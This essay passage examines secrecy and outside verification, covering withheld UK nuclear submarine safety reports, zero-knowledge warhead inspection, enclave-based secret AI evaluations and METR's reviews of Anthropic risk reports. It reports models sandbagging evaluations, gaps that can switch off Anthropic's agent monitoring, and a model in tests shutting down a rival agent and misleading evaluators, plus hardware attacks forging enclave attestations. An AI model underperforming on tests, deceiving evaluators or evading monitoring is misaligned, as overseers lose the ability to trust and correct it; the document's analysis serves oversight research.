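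The ministry also argued that an attack on Britain would be so catastrophic that the public had an overwhelming interest in not raising the risk "even slightly". This reasoning could justify withholding almost anything about defence, and it leaves out the risk of a nuclear accident. An accident could also be catastrophic, and secrecy may slightly raise the risk of one if it lets the ministry put off repairs or recruitment, so a fair decision has to compare both changes in risk.

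The tribunal heard the case in December 2019, partly in sessions that Burt could not attend. The official record of the First-tier Tribunal's *Ministry of Defence;Peter Burt v Information Commissioner* (2021) dates the ruling 2 July 2021. Peace News reports that the tribunal had decided the case in September 2020 and that the official explanation for the delay was Covid. The barristers at 5 Essex Chambers suspected that a lengthy security check had caused it.

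Judge Chris Hughes accepted the ministry's case. According to The Ferret's *‘Devastating’ nuclear accident risks kept under wraps*, he distinguished the earlier reports, which dealt with the maintenance of existing submarines, from later ones, which would discuss the new Dreadnought class. Foreign states had presumably studied the information in the earlier reports, but might not yet have what the later ones would contain.

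This is the ministry's best argument, and it is more specific and plausible than a general appeal to the mosaic argument. The Dreadnoughts are due to enter service in the early 2030s, so details of their design will remain useful to an adversary for decades. That justifies removing passages about the Dreadnoughts, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding findings about staff shortages or the overall safety rating.

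Hughes also relied on Russia's increasingly aggressive behaviour, including its seizure of Crimea and the attempted murder of the former intelligence agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The dates don't fit the ministry's change of policy well. The ministry released the 2014-15 report after Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, and the Salisbury attack came in March 2018, five months after Fallon's decision. Both events may still be good evidence that the risk had grown by the time of the hearing.

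Hughes acknowledged that the tribunal had heard no evidence of a hostile state using the earlier reports. That is only weak evidence that they were harmless, since an intelligence service would be unlikely to reveal what it had read. David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, which monitors the British weapons programme, objected that Russia has operated nuclear submarines since the 1950s and could work out any really serious problem from other sources. That may be true of old reactors, but less so of a new design.

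### The comparison with a business

Hughes compared the ministry to a car designer or a firm of solicitors that gives confidential information to its regulator. He reasoned that the regulator needs access so that it can assure the public, but also has some duty to keep what it inspects confidential.

The comparison works for the material the ministry shows its inspectors. A carmaker would be reluctant to open its files to a regulator that would then publish the drawings for next year's model, and submarine drawings need far more protection.

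The judge's comparison works less well for the regulator's conclusions. A car buyer can usually find out whether a model has passed its safety tests, but Bebb had refused to give the nuclear programme's ratings. A buyer who distrusts one manufacturer can also choose another, while people living near Faslane have no such choice. In the judge's examples, an independent body assures the public, but in the nuclear case the public has to rely on the ministry's account of what its own regulator found.

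The civil nuclear regulator had privately told the ministry that it disagreed with the decision to stop publishing the defence reports, and Burt gave the Commissioner examples of documents the regulator had released about Devonport dockyard and the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Those releases suggest that a regulator can publish criticism of sensitive sites without disclosing everything it has inspected there. The tribunal and the Commissioner disagreed about how much of the report needed protection, and because both had considered secret evidence, an outsider cannot tell which judged it better.

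### The decisions of 2026

By 2026 the ministry was withholding much simpler information than the regulator's reports. The Ferret had asked it for descriptions of six "nuclear site events" at Faslane in 2023 and early 2024. The ministry defined these as events with an actual or potential release of radioactivity to the environment. In 2018 it had given outline accounts of some of the more serious incidents at the base, but it now refused to say what had happened in these six events.

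The Information Commissioner's Office upheld the refusal on 26 February in *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2026), but found that the ministry had missed the legal deadlines for both answering the request and reviewing its answer. In a second case, decided on 30 March, the Information Commissioner's Office (2026) let the ministry withhold the number of submariners who had left the navy for personal reasons in each of the last ten years. The ministry had again replied late.

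*Trident problems hidden in 'more volatile world'* (Edwards, 2026) describes a third decision, also in March, that let the ministry withhold the average length of Trident patrols. Long patrols can put crews under stress and threaten safety. On 18 April, HMS Vanguard returned from 205 days at sea. A specialist website reported the patrol's length, and the prime minister came to welcome the crew. An adversary could therefore learn the length of at least some patrols from public sources. The ministry could reply that ten years of official figures would reveal a trend more reliably than scattered sightings.

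The Commissioner made these decisions after receiving confidential submissions from the ministry, and accepted that international security had deteriorated. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes that premise much stronger than it was in 2017. But worse international security does not by itself show that publishing a particular statistic would be dangerous, and a requester who cannot read the ministry's submissions cannot point out mistakes in them.

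A Scottish case involving the same naval base had a different result. In *Environmental issues with radioactivity at His Majesty’s Naval Base (HMNB) Clyde* (2025), the Scottish Information Commissioner ordered Scotland's environment agency to release some of the files it had withheld partly on national security grounds, but agreed that the rest should stay secret. According to Edwards, the files revealed that radioactive waste from the nearby nuclear weapon store at Coulport had polluted Loch Long in 2019. The Ferret reported that the ministry maintained the events had "no impact on the environment".

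Scottish law requires an authority to show more serious harm before it can withhold information, which may explain the difference. People near the base learned about the pollution because a Scottish agency also held records of it, but they have no other source for the regulator's reports.

### Nuclear safety in the 2025-26 report

The ministry still publishes the wider annual report of the Defence Safety Authority, the regulator's parent body. The Authority grades its confidence in the safety arrangements of eight defence organisations in the *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (Defence Safety Authority, 2026). Three get "moderate" and five, including the navy, get "limited", the next grade down. The organisation that runs the nuclear programme has no grade in the table, and the only explanation, given in a footnote, is that the Authority reports on it "at a higher security classification".

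The Authority does make a few general remarks about nuclear safety. It had raised significant concerns about the submarine flotilla the year before and now calls the navy's response "first-class". At Faslane and Devonport it still finds ageing infrastructure, shortages of qualified staff and problems with baseline safety cases, the written arguments that an activity is safe. It judges that better management is stabilising the position at both sites.

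These remarks suggest that the staffing concerns in the regulators' published reports have lasted into 2026. They also weaken the case for total secrecy, because the ministry evidently considers it safe to name two nuclear bases and describe the kinds of problem they have. Readers still cannot learn how serious the problems are, whether the regulator now has enough staff, or how its rating has changed since 2015.

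The Authority also criticises a widespread habit in the armed forces of treating governance activity and "expressions of confidence" as proof that risks are under control. Its evidence indicates that neither reliably predicts safe outcomes. This is a good reason to doubt Nicholls's argument that the public can be reassured by the mere existence of a regulator.

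## Proving a fact about a secret object without revealing it

Peter Burt had to argue against evidence he could not read. In all the cases so far, checking a secret safety claim meant seeing the secret, and whoever saw it could pass on only part of what they learned. Arms control researchers have looked for a way to check a claim about a secret object without learning the secret. Under a treaty on dismantling warheads, inspectors need to confirm that the object presented to them is a real warhead, but its owner will not let them learn the design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes the fraud inspectors have to rule out, in which a state dismantles a mock-up and keeps the real warhead in a secret store.

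Measuring the warhead directly reveals too much about its design. In 1989 the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to measure the gamma rays from one of its weapons, and their publications are probably still the most precise public source on how a real nuclear weapon is built.

The usual solution was an information barrier, an electronic device that takes the sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that neither side could trust such a device, because the inspector might extract data from it and the owner might rig it to show green for a harmless object. A simpler test, such as checking for a minimum mass of plutonium, reveals less, but a cheat would know exactly what a fake needs to contain.

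### Marbles and neutrons

In the 1980s the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed in 2012 to do this with physical objects. (Glaser and Goldston worked at Princeton, and Barak at Microsoft Research.)

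They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the buckets match in all nine, he can be fairly confident about the tenth, because he would have had only a one in ten chance of missing a single mismatched pair. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot work out that number because he never saw how many marbles were already in the buckets.

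For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The next version, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay until someone counts them. The detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. An inspection goes as follows:

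1. The inspector picks a warhead at random at a base where warheads are deployed. It becomes the reference item, and the host, the country that owns the weapons, seals it in a container.
2. The two sides agree on a number, *N*max, roughly the count that a detector would record with nothing in the neutron beam.
3. The inspector announces the angle from which the beam will pass through the objects and where the detectors will stand.
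4. The host knows the design and can work out the count *N*exp that a genuine warhead would produce in each detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference, so that *N*pre + *N*exp = *N*max. The host prepares two such sets and covers them so that nobody can read the preloads.
5. The inspector decides which set goes behind the reference item and which behind the object under test.
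6. After the exposure, the inspector counts the bubbles. If the two objects match, every detector shows *N*max, apart from random noise.

The inspector knew *N*max in advance, so a flat result reveals nothing about the warhead.

Suppose that *N*max is 5,000, the figure in the simulations that the three published in Nature in 2014, and that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 1,500 bubbles in one detector. The host preloads that detector with about 3,500. Counts of random events scatter by roughly the square root of their average, so the total will typically miss 5,000 by about √5,000 ≈ 71. Now suppose a fake absorbs more neutrons and adds only 1,150 bubbles. The total falls to 4,650, a shortfall of 350, which is about five times the typical scatter. Chance would produce a deviation that large in a given detector less than once in a million measurements. In an array of 367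 detectors, as in the 2013 design, fewer than one genuine item in a thousand would show even one such reading. A fake that absorbs fewer neutrons than a genuine warhead would produce an excess instead.

The preload must be random too. If the host could put exactly 3,500 bubbles in the detector every time, only the other 1,500 would vary, and repeated totals would scatter by about 39 instead of 71. An inspector could then square 39 to recover the secret number. Randomizing the preload prevents this but makes the test less sensitive, because a shortfall of 350 is then only about five times the scatter instead of nine.

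### Why the inspector chooses

A host with a fake could preload one set of detectors to complement the fake, so that it gives a flat result, and another set to complement the genuine reference item. If the inspector assigns the two sets at random, the fake gets its own set only half the time, and otherwise both results are wrong. With fresh preloads in each round, a cheating host escapes detection for *k* rounds with a probability of about (1/2)^*k*, which is 3% after five rounds and about one in a million after twenty. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

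This assumes that the measurement always detects a mismatch. Suppose it misses one in ten, and that the host offers nine fakes along with one genuine reference item. The reference gets the right preload by chance one time in ten. In the other nine cases, the measurement still has a one-in-ten chance of missing the mismatch, so the host's overall chance of cheating undetected is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A second independent round reduces it to under 4%.

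The secret is safe only if the objects match. If the host presents a fake, the detectors record a pattern that shows how the fake differs from the warhead, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. But an honest host who slightly misaligns a container would also leak information. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host then checks the detectors in private and releases them only if they show no pattern, and the inspector uses the photographs to confirm that nobody altered the detectors after they were photographed.

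### What the experiments found

In 2016 a Princeton team tried the method with real neutrons. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors behind it. They measured an identical pattern and four altered ones, exposing each ten times to bring *N*max to about 1,200. The table gives the chance that a genuine item would deviate from a flat result by at least as much as each pattern did.

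| Pattern under the hood | Chance of a genuine item deviating this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added, or one removed | At most about 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method worked well for large changes. The last row is borderline, since an inspector who rejects anything below 5% would catch the fake, but one who rejects only below 1% would accept it. More counts or more rounds would settle it, but the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how small a difference matters.

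The team used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy. Princeton University (2016) listed several unresolved questions, including how to obtain and confirm the target warhead, how to look after the preloaded detectors so both sides trust them, and whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at real warheads.

The choice of neutron energy creates a weakness. Glaser and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, and the far more common uranium-238 respond to these neutrons in much the same way. A host could therefore keep the uranium-235 and present a warhead of the same shape made from uranium-238. Glaser and colleagues proposed adding slower neutrons to detect this substitution, and others have developed methods that identify isotopes directly.

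*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, 2017) reports tests at MIT that use gamma rays, which each isotope emits at characteristic energies. A foil in the gamma rays' path contains unknown amounts of the same isotopes and scrambles the signal, so the inspector can compare two objects but cannot determine what either contains. The MIT team distinguished stand-ins for a genuine warhead and a hoax with high confidence. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a similar experiment with slower neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb at particular energies.

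*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes the most direct test of the uranium problem. The experimenters used plates of highly enriched uranium as the reference and plates of depleted uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238, as the hoax. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed, and measurements of the depleted plates differed noticeably from them. To protect the secret, the system recorded counts in only two narrow bands of neutron arrival times. But plates are much simpler than a warhead, and none of these experiments used a real one.

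### A match with what?

All these methods can show that one object matches another, but not that the reference item is genuine. Inspectors have to infer that from where they found it, on the reasonable assumption that a country does not arm its missiles with fakes, and then guard it continuously until the measurement. The 2019 experimenters imagine inspectors selecting the reference item during an unannounced visit to a missile base. A match also cannot reveal warheads that the host never declared.

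A match is even weaker evidence of safety. Two Mark 39 bombs of the type that fell at Goldsboro would have matched almost perfectly, and both would have had the same inadequate arm/safe switch. If cleared reviewers had first examined one weapon and found that it met the safety criteria, a match could help show that others were built the same way. But a neutron image that can barely detect a missing cube of steel would be unlikely to reveal a worn contact inside a switch. The outsider would also still be relying on the reviewers' finding that the first weapon met the criteria.

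### Running a secret test on a secret model

AI developers and the people who test their models have a similar problem, except that both sides have something to hide. The developer wants to keep others from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The evaluator wants to hide the test questions, because a model that has trained on them will get a misleadingly high score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had trained on test questions.

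The proposed solution is an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of which software is running inside. The attestation identifies software and data by their digests, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single bit. Publishing a model's digest commits the developer to that model without revealing it.

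Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype at Cambridge. Their procedure is:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that marks the answers.
2. The enclave starts up and attests to its software. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation before sending anything.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
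4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the digests of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When people later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which checks that its digest matches the one in the log.

The last step stops a developer from testing a cautious model and selling a different one. Comparing digests is much stricter than comparing neutron images because digests have no noise and the comparison allows no tolerance. But this strictness is a problem when the developer cannot test the exact model it sells.

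The prototype ran into this problem. Its enclave had no graphics processor and little memory, so Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model, Llama-3.1-8B, by storing its weights less precisely. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, and they suggest that a developer could then use the compressed model's test results to sell the original. Their results give reason for caution, because the compressed model got 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test and the uncompressed version got 58.9%, though the two also ran with different settings. The rates of toxic answers were closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

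The prototype was also slow and expensive. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, while an ordinary graphics processor managed 202. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7, but by their own price table that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

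### The Google pilot

Trask and colleagues used such an enclave, with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, to test a model with secret weights, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Many of them work at Google, and the rest at its partners in the pilot. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, supplied encrypted prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers from a reserve that no model had processed. The prompts belonged to MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. An earlier pilot in 2024, with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute, had used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

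This was progress, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. In principle, each side can hide parts of its code, provided the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google's model depended on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could check all of it, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

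The usual argument for enclaves is that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude against the customer. That argument is much weaker when the cloud company is also the developer under test. The pilot still protected well against accidental leaks, in which test questions end up in a log and then in training data, but it was less convincing against a developer determined to see the questions. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these problems and plan to work on them.

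The pilot showed outsiders that the procedure can run, but not how safe the model is, because the model's scores were not published. The figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the pilot. The main obstacle in the pilot was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. Trask and colleagues expect to need clusters of enclaves for the biggest ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on checking how a developer trained a model, calls it impractical to train a modern large model inside a single enclave.

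### Trusting the hardware

The warhead researchers chose bubble detectors so that nobody would have to trust the other side's electronics. An AI model cannot run without electronics, so anyone relying on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers used equipment costing under a thousand dollars to extract the secret signing keys from current hardware. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Imamura, who works for a company in this field, therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the enclave, but in the Google pilot the company under test hosted it.

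Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. However, producing them takes more resources as the computation becomes more complex, and Imamura considers them impractical for work as heavy as a large audit. Schnabl and colleagues also note that such proofs for AI models are orders of magnitude slower.

In a warhead inspection, each extra round makes cheating harder because the host has to pass every one. Repetition instead helps a developer who can choose which certificates to publish, since one pass is enough. If a model has a one-in-five chance of passing a test whose result varies from run to run, the chance of at least one pass in ten runs is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and the resulting certificate would be genuine. Imamura warns that a certificate means only that this audit gave this result, "not 'no audit ever failed.'" He advises the people who rely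 on certificates to specify in advance which audit they require. They should also ask for every run, including the failures, to go into the public log. Secret questions help too, because a developer cannot rehearse a test that only the auditor holds.

### A verified score is only as good as the test

Suppose an enclave works as intended and certifies that a model answered 500 dangerous prompts without one harmful reply. By the formula used earlier for the 32 weapon accidents, this shows with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.6% of such prompts. A million such prompts could still produce about 6,000 harmful replies. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a kind of misuse that the auditor did not think of, just as separate tests of two strong links don't show how likely an accident is to defeat both at once.

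Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test. They can confirm that the model got a certain score on a test with a certain digest, but they cannot read the questions to check their difficulty or relevance. In the Cambridge design a regulator approves the test, so outsiders have to trust the regulator's judgement instead of the developer's, which is probably an improvement. The auditor could also publish the questions after retiring them.

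A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model hid a dangerous ability this way, an enclave would certify its low score just as it would an accurate one. Human reviewers with access to the developer's records might notice a problem and try a different question, which a fixed test cannot do.

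## AI developers' risk reports and the people who see the full version

An enclave can certify how a model scored on a fixed test, but AI developers base their safety claims on much more than test scores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it estimates how large the risks from its models are and explains why it considers them acceptable. Its argument depends on how it trained a model, what its employees use the model for, what has gone wrong so far, and whether its monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved. Most of that evidence is in the company's records. The public gets a version of the report with passages removed, and several times since 2025 an outside group has read the full version.

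METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff are cleared reviewers, like the members of the Drell panel. A congressional committee secured the panel's access, but METR has had to agree on terms with each company it reviews.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

The public can test a released AI model in ways it cannot test a warhead. Anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to the model, compare it with last year's, or try to get it to help with a crime. If the developer has published the model's weights, a researcher can run it without anyone's permission. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of the group's assessments, marks three assessments of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had no company involvement. METR did all the listed assessments of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in partnership with their developers.

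Such tests have limits even on a released model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says that results are hard to extend beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that results vary more when testers evaluate a whole system rather than a single model, and still more when they evaluate several AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) working together.

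Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and by late 2026 this had become a serious gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three models, known publicly as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, Anthropic's progress was no faster than before. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. An outsider could therefore have tested every public Claude model correctly and still missed the acceleration.

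Outsiders also cannot examine internal use, training incidents or many safeguards. A customer can test whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but not whether the company would notice an agent tampering with company code.

### The sabotage risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial risk report, as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for severe risks. The report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. This is more candid than telling a president that a probability "approaches zero", but it gives no number, and it is hard to say what evidence would contradict "very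 low".

Two other Anthropic employees and METR (2025) reviewed the report. METR found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version accurately showed where the redactions were. Readers of the public version could not have checked either finding. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions during the process, which METR described in an appendix.

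The next report covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR examined the version of 11 February 2026 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and the version of 3 March in a second review with the same title. METR (2026) published both, with a list of the differences. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, and promised to write again if the published changes materially affected its opinions. Without a precaution like this, a developer could show its reviewer a different document from the one it publishes.

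METR saw the full text of Anthropic's risk report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR. METR thought Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly on the whole, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

METR disagreed more sharply in May, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model might automate research and development with catastrophic results. METR (2026) found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion, though that does not mean the risk was high. The criticism seems to have had some effect, because METR published an updated review expecting Anthropic to change the public version.

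The May review also exposed a kind of secrecy that readers easily overlook: evidence left out of a report, unlike a blacked-out passage, leaves no visible sign for them to ask about. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the section contained no specific redactions requested by Anthropic. METR nevertheless drew on non-public evidence, including the material from its earlier review, and tried to mark where this had influenced its conclusions. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

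### The August 2026 risk report

On 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against human intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」*, the company based the change on what its model Mythos 5 did in controlled tests designed to bring out bad behaviour. In one test, where several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also misled evaluators about the quality of its work. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish this, which makes the report more believable, but the new rating was still the company's own judgement.

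Anthropic was open about some weaknesses in its safeguards. rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the report from a security point of view, notes that the company's monitoring does not cover all the work its agents do and that there are simple ways to switch it off. The system passes about 50 records of agents' work a week to human reviewers. A reader would need to know the total number of records and how the system chooses among them to judge whether 50 is enough. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the full version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

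Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to represent interests other than those of its shareholders, can request an external review of a risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so. METR later read both the public and private versions as part of a larger investigation.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a developer that improves its models much faster than before has less time to discover dangerous abilities and build safeguards against them.

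In findings published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

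If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes account for the remaining 20%, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. With METR's high figure, a tripling, it would be 1.4 times. But the reader has to trust METR for both the doubling and the 80%, because most of the evidence for them is missing.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys, and documents on research that its AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic kept some particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and, in a few cases, refused to share relevant data.

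In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

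An outsider with the same data might have reached a different figure from METR's, because METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about the evidence and much of what Anthropic had cut was open to several plausible interpretations. But METR seems to have weighed weak evidence sensibly where readers can follow its reasoning. For example, employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

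METR also compared the public August risk report with the private one and with other internal data, and told the public that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public version. The August report covered events only up to mid-July, which may explain part of the difference.

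### Claims that nobody outside has confirmed

The same question came up in Anthropic's system cards, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

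METR lists an assessment of Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, so the model had some outside testing. But the claimed speed-up is the company's, and nobody can measure it by testing one released model. For about six weeks, readers of the Opus 5.5 card had only Anthropic's statement to rely on. METR's later findings are consistent with a speed-up of "at least 1.5", although the low end of its overall range, 1.3, would contradict that.

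Another of the company's figures is harder to check. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, and said its own models made the ratings. Employees told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic counts work under human supervision as led by Claude. But an outsider would need samples of the rated work to judge whether 26% is reasonable.

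### Which redactions the developers' reasons justify

Developers say they withhold information because criminals could misuse it, thieves could use it to steal the model, and competitors could copy valuable methods. Each reason justifies withholding different information.

Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold the details of gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. A person who knew how to switch the monitoring off could exploit the gap, and so could a model that had learned about it in training. Anthropic still told readers that the gaps exist, so they know where its argument is weak. Once the company has permanently closed a gap, this reason no longer applies, and it could publish the details.

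Fear of theft justifies keeping secret how a company protects a model's weights, but it is a poor reason to withhold a safety rating, a test result, or the fact that a safeguard failed.

Trade secrets are the difficult case. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the November cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That, he said, would increase the risk that worried METR.

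This is a serious argument for removing technical methods. A competitor could learn where to look even from a table showing which part of training had improved most. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Readers cannot tell which passages it removed for safety and which for profit. It would help to apply Peter Burt's test of specificity, which is to ask what harm publishing each passage would cause.

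McCandlish's reasoning is also a much weaker reason to keep evidence from overseers. Giving a competitor's engineers a roadmap might speed up the race, but a legislative committee or regulator that must keep the document secret does not build models. Thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

### Who receives the full version by law

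California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years.

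But the law does not require developers to routinely file the full version with the state. For models in internal use, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries, so a citizen cannot request them. Officials therefore receive more about internal models than the public does, but only in the developer's own summary, whereas the GAO and the Pantex inspectors could ask for the underlying documents.

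New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives an overseer the most information. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally unredacted, by the time they put the model on the market. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the officials must keep what they receive confidential. The public depends on the AI Office much as it depended on the Atomic Energy Commission, though the AI Office does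 not build the models it oversees. Because the code's timetable is tied to a model's release, the code is less useful for models that a company keeps for itself.

| | Who gets the evidence | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state gets summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Framework and transparency reports, with explained redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act | A state office, from January 2027 | Largely as in California |
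| EU code of practice | The AI Office gets the report on each model, normally unredacted | A summary, where necessary |

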